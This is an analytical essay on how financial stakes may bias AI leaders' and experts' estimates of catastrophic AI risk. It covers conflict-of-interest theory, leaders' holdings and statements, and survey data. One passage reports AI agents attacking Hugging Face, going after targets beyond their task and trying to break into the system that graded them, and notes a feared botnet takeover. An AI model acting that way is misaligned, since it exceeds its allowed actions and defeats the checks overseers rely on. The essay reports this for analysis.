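# Financial stakes and expert estimates of AI risk: bias, disclosure, recusal and discounting

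## Financial conflicts of interest and how they can bend a risk estimate

Someone has a financial conflict of interest when other people rely on their judgement and that judgement could gain or lose them money. Medicine, finance and government all have rules for such conflicts, since the people who know a product best are often paid by its maker. Similarly, many of the best-known estimates of how dangerous AI could become come from people with a financial stake in it, meaning shares, options, pay, funding or business that gains or loses value with the product they are assessing.

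Two executives who both do better when demand for AI grows have given very different estimates of its risk, so if money biased their estimates, it did so in opposite directions. In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Nvidia mainly supplies developers (the companies that train large general-purpose models), and Hong (2026) notes in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that its chips are behind much of the industry's expansion.

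### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) defines a professional's primary interest as the purpose of the work, such as a patient's welfare or the soundness of research. A secondary interest is typically money, but it can also be promotion, fame or favours to friends. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted almost the same wording in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*.

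Under this definition, a conflict of interest is a situation and implies no fault. It exists whether or not the money has influenced anyone. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and the committee concentrated on money because regulators can measure it more easily than ambition, not because money corrupts more.

People who learn that they have a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money sway them, and point to their record. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, responds that outsiders can seldom establish someone's motives, that a serious attempt would be intrusive, and that decision makers do not always know their own motives. Asking to be judged on the decision rather than on one's finances is a better defence, but most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and the few who can may be able to do so only after the harm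 is done. This problem is worse for a probability of catastrophe than for medical decisions, because nobody can check an estimate of 25% in time to use the result, and a single outcome would not settle whether 25% had been the right number.

Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee assessed the likelihood of undue influence by the size of the stake, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It assessed the possible harm by the importance of the primary interest, the reach of the consequences, and the weakness of any independent check. A founder who estimates the danger of his own company's technology has a serious conflict by nearly all of these criteria.

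The comparison with medicine is imperfect, however, because a doctor has an acknowledged duty to the patient, while a chief executive's job is openly to advance a company. One could argue that nobody should expect neutral testimony from him. But the definition still applies to the extent that legislators and the public treat his risk estimate as expert judgement, which they plainly do. A chart from Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sensibly flags people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI, with a note that the flag is not an accusation of dishonesty.

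### Three things that go by the name of risk estimate

Amodei's 25% is a personal degree of belief, reached by no fixed method, and such figures are sensitive to framing. In September 2026 he told CNN that he "used to talk" in unconditional probabilities because they were easy to express, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. He now preferred to say that the danger was very low if the industry and governments took the right path and possibly much higher if they did not. He said in the same interview that a single percentage made it sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

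Suppose a person thinks catastrophe has a 2% chance if companies take precautions and a 40% chance if they race, and considers the two courses equally likely. The unconditional probability is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. On television, this person can choose to give 2%, 21% or 40% and still be honestly reporting the same opinion.

A developer's finding that a model falls below a danger threshold is much narrower. The company describes in advance a level of capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Its staff then test the model and decide whether it has reached that level. This still requires discretion. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic has told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot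 guarantee it will spot every capability it ought to restrict. If staff decide that a model has reached the threshold, the company immediately faces a later launch or a weaker product.

Anthropic made that admission in its S-1, the registration document for its share offering, in October 2026. Companies that sell shares to the American public have to list what could go wrong, and their lawyers write the list with future lawsuits in mind. Anthropic's includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a comparison accompanying Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length of the section is a poor guide to how likely the risks are. A risk factor of this sort is a statement to investors that something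 could happen, usually without a probability, so readers can't compare it with an individual's probability estimate.

### Four routes from stake to estimate

The first route is motivated reasoning, the tendency to demand less evidence for a welcome conclusion than for an unwelcome one. For example, an engineer with stock options who runs an ambiguous safety test might write up the result if the model passes, but look for a bug and rerun the test if it fails. Both reactions are defensible, but because she checks failures harder than passes, the errors that survive over many tests will mostly favour release. This can happen without her noticing. The Institute of Medicine committee cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, possibly without the person's awareness. That research was not about AI staff, so applying it to them is an analogy.

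A financial stake can also shape the pool of people who give estimates without changing anybody's mind. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. In their example, drug companies backed only researchers whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic heart drugs were safe and effective, and the funding helped those researchers become prominent. Hiring and resignation can have the same effect inside an AI company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If nine employees put the chance of disaster at 5% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the average is 9.5%. When the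 tenth resigns, the average drops to 5%, though no one has learned anything new about the risk. Selection could equally raise the average at a company whose concern about the danger attracts recruits.

Suppression of unwelcome findings is harder to detect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that staff scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They describe four Meta employees who gave the US Congress internal documents to support claims that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children using its virtual-reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. Companies can also leave unfavourable results unpublished. Facebook employees published a study of a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman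 and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. Selective publication can mislead even if every published result is correct, and an outsider who estimates an AI model's risk from its developer's publications faces the same problem.

The last route is the choice of question or definition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example involving the p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. In one study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers counted results with p below 0.1. A later collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, and the researchers reported no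 significant effect. The corrected result would still have counted under the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and the objection is only that favorable and unfavorable results were held to different standards.

Part of the disagreement between Amodei and Huang comes from the same source. Huang was talking about 2030, while Amodei gave no date. Amodei was also asked about the destruction of humanity but answered with the phrase "really, really badly", which could also describe much less severe outcomes. Someone could therefore hold both opinions.

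### Which way does the money push?

In most industries, companies have an obvious incentive to understate the risks of their products. Evidence of harm invites regulation, which costs money, so tobacco and asbestos companies hid the evidence or cast doubt on it. An AI developer has the same incentive, and it also has customers to reassure.

Critics of the AI companies describe a second, opposite incentive to play up the danger, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which attracts investors. Shortly after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Axios reported, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, that observers widely treated his post as a communications blunder or as calculated "fear marketing". These two readings imply opposite effects on the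 company's value. Alarm might also lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals most, because fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden for them. Amodei has vehemently denied that he is seeking to control the industry, according to Fortune (2025). Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* describes Huang's theory that companies asking for a slowdown may want protection from liability for the harm their products do.

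Huang's position can be questioned on the same grounds. Fear of AI threatens demand for chips, which gives him a reason to dismiss that fear. He argues that his interest lies in safety, since Nvidia's value "would be diminished" if its products were not deployed safely, according to BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims*. A critic can claim that almost any stake creates almost any bias. Thompson noticed a similar problem in medicine, where students might discount even a professor's criticisms of industry because they suspected him of overcompensating for his ties to it.

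The direction of the bias probably depends on the kind of estimate. For a threshold finding, the pressure is mostly downward, because a finding of danger delays revenue and earns little credit. A statement to investors is under pressure in both directions, since the lawyers want every danger included and the sellers want a good price. That may be why readers of Anthropic's filing disagree so sharply. Mills presented its warnings as extraordinary, while the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound normal. Personal probabilities are the hardest case, and knowing that someone has a stake is not enough to tell which way to correct their estimate.

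### The remedies, from weakest to strongest

Disclosure means telling the audience, or an overseer, about the stake. It is popular because it is cheap and requires little change, as Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* observes. Thompson considers it often necessary but usually insufficient, because the listener may not know what to do with the information. It also works only if people disclose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand individuals whom Meta said it had funded or given fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. Because one count is of people and the other is of publications, the gap doesn't show how often funding was concealed. The papers they found that disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests are more telling.

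Weighting means acting on the disclosure by giving more credence to independent work and less to work by people with a financial stake. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want editors and reviewers to treat independence as a strength of a study, like any other feature of its method that reduces bias. There is a separate dispute over whether audiences should make this adjustment at all, and how large it should be.

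Recusal removes a person with a conflict from the decision. For example, a medical body may bar a drug company's employees from the committee that writes guidelines on the company's drug. Recusal can be partial. Thompson suggests that a patent holder might advise on dosage in a trial but not lead the trial. An authority may also grant a waiver, which lets the person take part despite the conflict.

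Through divestiture, a person can stay in their role but remove the financial stake by selling the shares or giving them up. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the holdings without telling the owner what they are, is a milder alternative. Neither measure addresses friendships, reputation or the hope of a future job, and neither reveals a suppressed finding.

Structural independence gives the judgement to people whose pay, data and choice of questions do not depend on the company. It is the only remedy that addresses all four routes to bias, but partial versions can fall short. In the 2020 election project, the academics did not work for Meta, but Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent rapporteur called this arrangement "independence by permission".

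This ranking is a simplification. Thompson treats divestiture as a way to manage conflicts and prohibition as a separate, stricter category, and in practice institutions combine several measures. Strong measures also exclude people with relevant expertise. Thompson accepts that the inventor of a treatment may have to help design its trial for the results to be valid. The Ash Center at Harvard describes a warning from Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung about rules that go too far. The example is an education economist whom such rules kept away from federal student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, was still paying off a student loan.

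## AI company leaders' estimates of catastrophe and what they own

To adjust a leader's risk estimate for his financial stake, readers need to know both what he said and what he owns. For most AI company leaders, at least one of these is vague or missing. Amodei is the exception, because he gave his 25% estimate at a dated public event and Anthropic's filings for its November 2026 share offering list the exact number of shares he owns.

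### What the leaders own

Amodei had 240,637,980 shares before the offering, sold 3,378,378 and kept 237,259,602, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which cites the prospectus. At the offering price of $83, the shares he kept are worth about $19.7 billion. A little over 1% of them are options and stock awards, so the true value is slightly lower. The prospectus lists his holding as 3.2% of the Class A shares, which are only one class of the company's stock. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), the seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, or an average of roughly 1.4% each.

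All seven have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. That would leave Amodei with about $3.9 billion at the offering price. The pledge shrinks his personal gain, but he still has a reason to want the share price to hold up, since he plans to give away nearly $16 billion in shares.

The stake of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to determine. He holds more than $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to a court document described in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). In 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Yellow's *Altman Concedes Indirect OpenAI Stake At Federal Trial* reports that he conceded at trial in May 2026 to an indirect stake through another entity, which he had not mentioned to the committee. Yellow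 relies partly on a local outlet's account and does not give the stake's size. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified at the same trial that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. That is about 3.5% of OpenAI's valuation at the time, $852 billion, and far more than Altman is known to hold.

The figure usually given for Huang is his total wealth, which Forbes put at $154.4 billion on 9 November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). This outside estimate does not show how many Nvidia shares he owns, and it was soon out of date. Huang resigned as chief executive and director three days later, for reasons unrelated to AI risk, and Nvidia's shares fell by more than 14% that morning before recovering part of the loss,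 according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). His resignation did not in itself reduce his shareholding.

News stories about other leaders' risk statements tend to give their jobs but not their holdings. Elon Musk runs the developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, and Google also owned 14% of Anthropic in 2025, according to Mint. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own AI company. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun are regarded as founders of the field, are a useful comparison because neither runs a commercial developer. However, Hinton worked for Google until 2023 and may still own shares in it.

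### What they have said

The journalist Garrison Lovely collected many of the older statements in late 2024 in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. The most recent evidence on Hassabis is his endorsement of Amodei's call to slow AI development, which Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

| Person | Statement about catastrophe | Date and occasion | Time span | Latest reported stake | How firm the stake is |
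|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | 17 September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit (Axios) | None | 237.3 million Anthropic shares, about $19.7 billion at the offering price (Financial Express) | Firm: prospectus |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Occasion not named (Axios) | None | Runs xAI; size not given | Role only |
| Altman | No percentage; AI will "probably, most likely" end the world (2015); does not think everyone will go extinct (2023) | June 2015, in public; November 2023, interview (Obsolete) | None | Over $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI (Reuters); indirect OpenAI stake (Yellow) | First part firm: court document. Second part of unknown size |
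| Hassabis | No percentage; supported Amodei's call to slow down | September 2026 (Alberto) | None | Heads Google DeepMind; holdings not given | Role only |
| Zuckerberg | No percentage; AI in development not "in the ballpark" of existential risk | April 2024 (Obsolete) | Work of the next year | Runs Meta; size not given | Role only |
| Huang | 0% chance of the world ending | September 2026, CBS interview | The year 2030 | Total wealth of $154.4 billion (Nairametrics) | Rough: Forbes estimate, not a shareholding |
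| LeCun | No percentage; says AI industrialists spread fear to capture regulators | Undated (Obsolete) | None | Own company; size not given | Role only |
| Hinton | 10%–20% chance of human extinction | Occasion not named (Axios) | None | No post at a developer since 2023; holdings not given | Unknown |
| Bengio | No percentage; warns that AI poses an extinction risk | From 2023 (Obsolete) | None | None known | Rests on Lovely's description of him as having no vested interest |

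This section has percentages for only four of the nine people, and two of those, Musk's and Hinton's, are second-hand. Axios repeats them without saying when or where the men gave them, so readers cannot tell what question either man was answering.

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

Amodei's figure is the highest in the table and Huang's the lowest, but the table's figures describe different outcomes. It is also unclear what Amodei was asked. According to Axios, the question was about the destruction of humanity, but in a post reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025), it was about the probability that AI "ends in disaster", which fits his reply better. He also put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75%. The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no room for a mediocre result, so he seems to have been dividing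 the future into good and bad outcomes rather than estimating the chance of extinction. If a third of his bad outcomes were extinction, his figure for extinction would be about 8%, below Hinton's range and well below Musk's upper limit.

Other leaders use the same words even more loosely. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an existential risk in 2023 and defined the term as very many people "harmed or killed", a definition that a war or a pandemic would also meet.

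A missing time span can also change how the estimates rank. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who publicly backed Coxon's warning, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios. His is one of the few estimates to name both an outcome and a period. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction over thirty years would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³), which is above the top of Hinton's range. If Hubinger thinks nearly all the danger falls in the next ten years, his thirty-year figure would be close to 10% and could be at the bottom of that range. Nobody can tell which man is more worried without knowing what period Hinton had in mind.

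Altman's estimate is the highest in the table if taken literally, since "probably, most likely" implies more than 50%, double Amodei's number. But few people would treat the line as a considered forecast, because Altman finished the sentence by saying that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Lovely describes his remarks on the subject as sometimes glib.

### Who warns and who dismisses

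For most of these leaders, what they say and do is a better guide to their views than percentages. Lovely used such evidence to test the theory that the industry plays up the danger for its own benefit. Critics on the left, and later the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance, have advanced versions of this theory, some adding that fear of extinction delays regulation or distracts from present harms. Lovely reasoned that if fear served the industry, its richest beneficiaries should be spreading it. In the two years after the release of ChatGPT, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion, yet Huang told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AI reaching human-level generality. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of a hostile AI overlord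 "overhyped". Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology firm who explicitly called AI an existential risk.

Executives at the specialised companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that AI could lead to human extinction, while the large diversified firms mostly played down the risk.

This division always had exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 open letter on extinction risk. A reader's comment under Lovely's essay quotes a February 2023 interview in which Nadella agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", according to Axios. Several people have reported that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, thinks AI could kill everyone and regards efforts to prevent it as sentimental.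 If these second-hand accounts are right, a person's lack of concern can come from their values rather than from a low estimate of the risk.

Lovely's comparison is evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence about individual companies, because their incentives differ. A firm that already sells advertising or office software has much to lose from regulation and little need to excite investors. A new company with no product has less to lose and needs investors, whom talk of danger may attract. Lovely partly allows for this when he writes that AI companies no longer need such fears to attract investors and engineers, if they ever did.

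Leaders' beliefs about AI may also have led them to acquire their stakes. People who thought early on that AI would be enormously powerful, for good or ill, were the most likely to start AI companies, and they would have held alarming views before they owned anything. Lovely favours this explanation. It also fits his second observation, that founders' warnings softened as their companies grew and they had to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators. In February 2015, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024, he published an essay on the future of AI that did not mention extinction and named disruption to jobs as the only specific downside. A month later, Amodei published 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation for gloom.

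### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies

Amodei's statements since then do not fit the softening pattern. In January 2026 he warned in a 38-page essay of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That September, two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

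His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. He wrote that this was mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He attached no probability to this, but he gave a mechanism and a period, so other people will be able to judge it much sooner than they can judge his 25%.

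Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, similar to what some banking regulators have inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that even an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) could now greatly reduce the risk.

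It is less clear how much the plan would cost Anthropic. Only the first step commits Anthropic to act without its rivals, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". But thezvi read the prospectus a few weeks later and concluded that recursive self-improvement was Anthropic's core business plan, that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it, and that it would not slow down alone. On that reading, Amodei's public warnings had grown stronger while the prospectus, which was written for investors, stayed mild.

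In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He repeated that the danger depends on the choices people make, and called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he still named loss of control as a danger and promised to take as long as necessary over safety, whatever the business pressure. His demands became more specific as his stake reached its highest value, but he no longer gave a single number for the risk, as he had in his earlier warning.

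Altman said he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the idea but said that while research was unlikely to slow, companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

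Zuckerberg replied on 15 September that each company could slow down by itself when safety required it. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to do the same (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He argued that any lab that neglected alignment would "fall behind", because customers would refuse to use agents that ignored their instructions and companies faced legal liability for harm (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). At a conference that month, Huang similarly said that safety was an engineering matter and that people could control what they had built, so there was less need for new rules or a slowdown (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

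The Muse delay is evidence for Zuckerberg's argument, since Meta gave up months of sales or use. But the incentives he describes work best for harms that customers notice and for which courts can set damages. They are much weaker against a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay, or one caused by a model that had seemed obedient until then.

Lovely's division therefore still held in 2026, when the heads of specialised developers asked for restraint and the heads of Meta and Nvidia rejected it. Competitive position explains this split about equally well. Alberto judges that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. An agreed limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve those two companies' lead, while Meta would lose its chance to catch up and Nvidia might sell fewer chips. Musk fits this explanation less easily because xAI is also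 behind the leaders, but his version of pacing would let xAI's research continue.

### People whose stakes changed

Comparing one person's estimates before and after their financial stake changed avoids comparing different personalities. The largest complication is that AI changed too, often in the same year. The estimates of someone whose stake stayed constant offer a rough check on how much the technology alone might have moved opinion.

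Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. His stake in Google may have held him back, but the progress of AI is also a plausible reason he spoke out. ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier, and Bengio, who had no job at a big technology company to leave, also became a prominent voice on extinction risk in 2023. Even if Hinton's job did restrain him, it may have affected only his public statements and not his private estimate, since his explanation concerns what he felt free to say.

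Musk went in the opposite direction. He had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI in 2023, which gave him an AI developer of his own to promote. In July 2025, just after xAI released Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome because he would at least like to be alive to see it, according to Axios. That suggests more acceptance of the risk, though not necessarily a lower estimate of it. The 20% figure is undated and could come from before or after he founded xAI, so it can't show whether his estimate changed. Musk was not disinterested before xAI either, since he had been OpenAI's main early funder. By 2026 he was in court seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI, which gives him a separate reason to describe this rival as reckless.

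LeCun's move is the least informative of these cases because his new company gives him much the same interest as Meta (formerly Facebook) did in a public that is not frightened of AI. If he keeps the same opinion, either sincere belief or bias could explain it. Lovely, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, reports that in 2014 Zuckerberg brought LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, to a meeting meant to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to the book, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. LeCun later became one of the loudest critics of what he considers fear-mongering by AI executives.

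Altman has the longest record. He was most alarmed in 2015, when OpenAI was starting as a non-profit, and much calmer by 2023 and 2024, as it became a large business. This looks like an effect of money, but a founder seeking donors and staff in 2015 also had something to gain from describing an urgent danger. Lovely accepts that Altman and others may have changed their minds as they watched AI develop. Altman moved part of the way back towards his earlier alarm in September 2026, after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company and made reassurance harder to offer. The timing of his stake in OpenAI is also unclear. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, so listeners could not adjust for the indirect holding that he conceded three years later.

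## Surveys that compare AI company staff with outside experts

Comparing a few famous leaders cannot show whether working for an AI company generally changes people's risk estimates, because the leaders differ in too many other ways. Surveys can compare larger groups, and they have found little difference between industry staff and other experts in forecasts of how AI will develop, and at most a small difference in concern about catastrophe. The two groups differ most clearly in how much they trust AI companies. However, surveys that ask for a probability of catastrophe have rarely published the answers by employer, and someone's employer is only a rough guide to how much money they have at stake.

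### Concern about catastrophe

The most direct comparison comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a small survey of 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, including 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 AI safety researchers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated averaged 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The statement that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks averaged 3.71, 3.95 and 4.71, respectively.

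Industry staff were therefore slightly less worried than academics, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Answers to the first statement had a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 1.19. With groups of 18 and 73, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.31 points, and the actual gap was 0.30. On other statements, industry staff seemed more concerned than academics. They were less inclined to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (2.71 against 2.93), or that safety work often wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). But 36% of them (only five or six people) wanted more powerful and general AI as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics.

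The much larger gap between safety researchers and everyone else is weak evidence about the influence of money. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, and people usually enter that line of work because they are already worried. Field's categories also overlap. A member of a developer's safety team could choose either "industry" or "AI safety", and each one who chose "AI safety" would remove a worried person from the industry average.

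A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, did ask for probabilities. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The team also looked up public information on a random sample of 369 respondents, such as gender, citations and whether they worked in industry or academia. Most of these factors had no statistically significant link to beliefs about when machines would outperform humans at every task or how that would turn out. The exceptions they name are gender and the region where someone took their first degree. A large industry effect would probably have shown up, but a sample of this size could miss a modest one.

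In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues, who ran that survey, had tried to limit the influence of such interests by describing the topic vaguely in their invitations and paying participants $50, so that people without strong opinions would also reply. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

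O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, and only 3% of researchers named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the earlier median of 5%, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

About 77% of the London respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits a company's interest in reassuring customers. But they were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which doesn't fit an interest in exciting investors. They also named job losses slightly more often (9% against 7%).

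The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the most recent probabilities of catastrophe. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group of AI experts every month. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, becoming only a capable assistant, and 10% if it progresses rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

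The institute's summary compares these experts with the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments, but it does not divide the experts by employer. For a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median estimates were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The experts could be more alarmed than the public because of their knowledge, their choice of career or their interests, and an average for all experts cannot separate these causes.

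MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has the same limitation, because its headline results combine experts from four groups, which MIT Sloan (2026) lists as industry, academia, government and civil society. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

### Forecasts of progress and of the economy

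A person's risk estimate depends partly on how fast they expect AI to improve. Suppose an employee and an outsider both accept the LEAP medians of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and consider only those two scenarios. The employee thinks rapid progress has a 60% chance, and the outsider thinks it has a 20% chance. The employee's overall estimate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%, and the outsider's is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The employee's estimate is almost twice as high, though they agree about how dangerous AI would be in each scenario. If working for an AI company made people expect faster progress, it could raise their risk estimates in this way.

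*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), LEAP's first report, found no sign of such a difference. The panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The researchers compared each pair of groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, which they described as similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone would give about 20, but the excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered all the questions and their answers were probably related.

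The finding applies less clearly to people with large stakes in AI developers. Only 20 of the 76 industry professionals worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If the researchers had compared those 20 with the 263 panellists outside industry, a standard test would have reliably detected only gaps of at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. That is more than twice the gap between industry and academia in Field's survey.

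The same report found a much bigger difference between the panel and the heads of AI companies. Several leaders had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and Amodei had said that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. The median panellist expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends implied.

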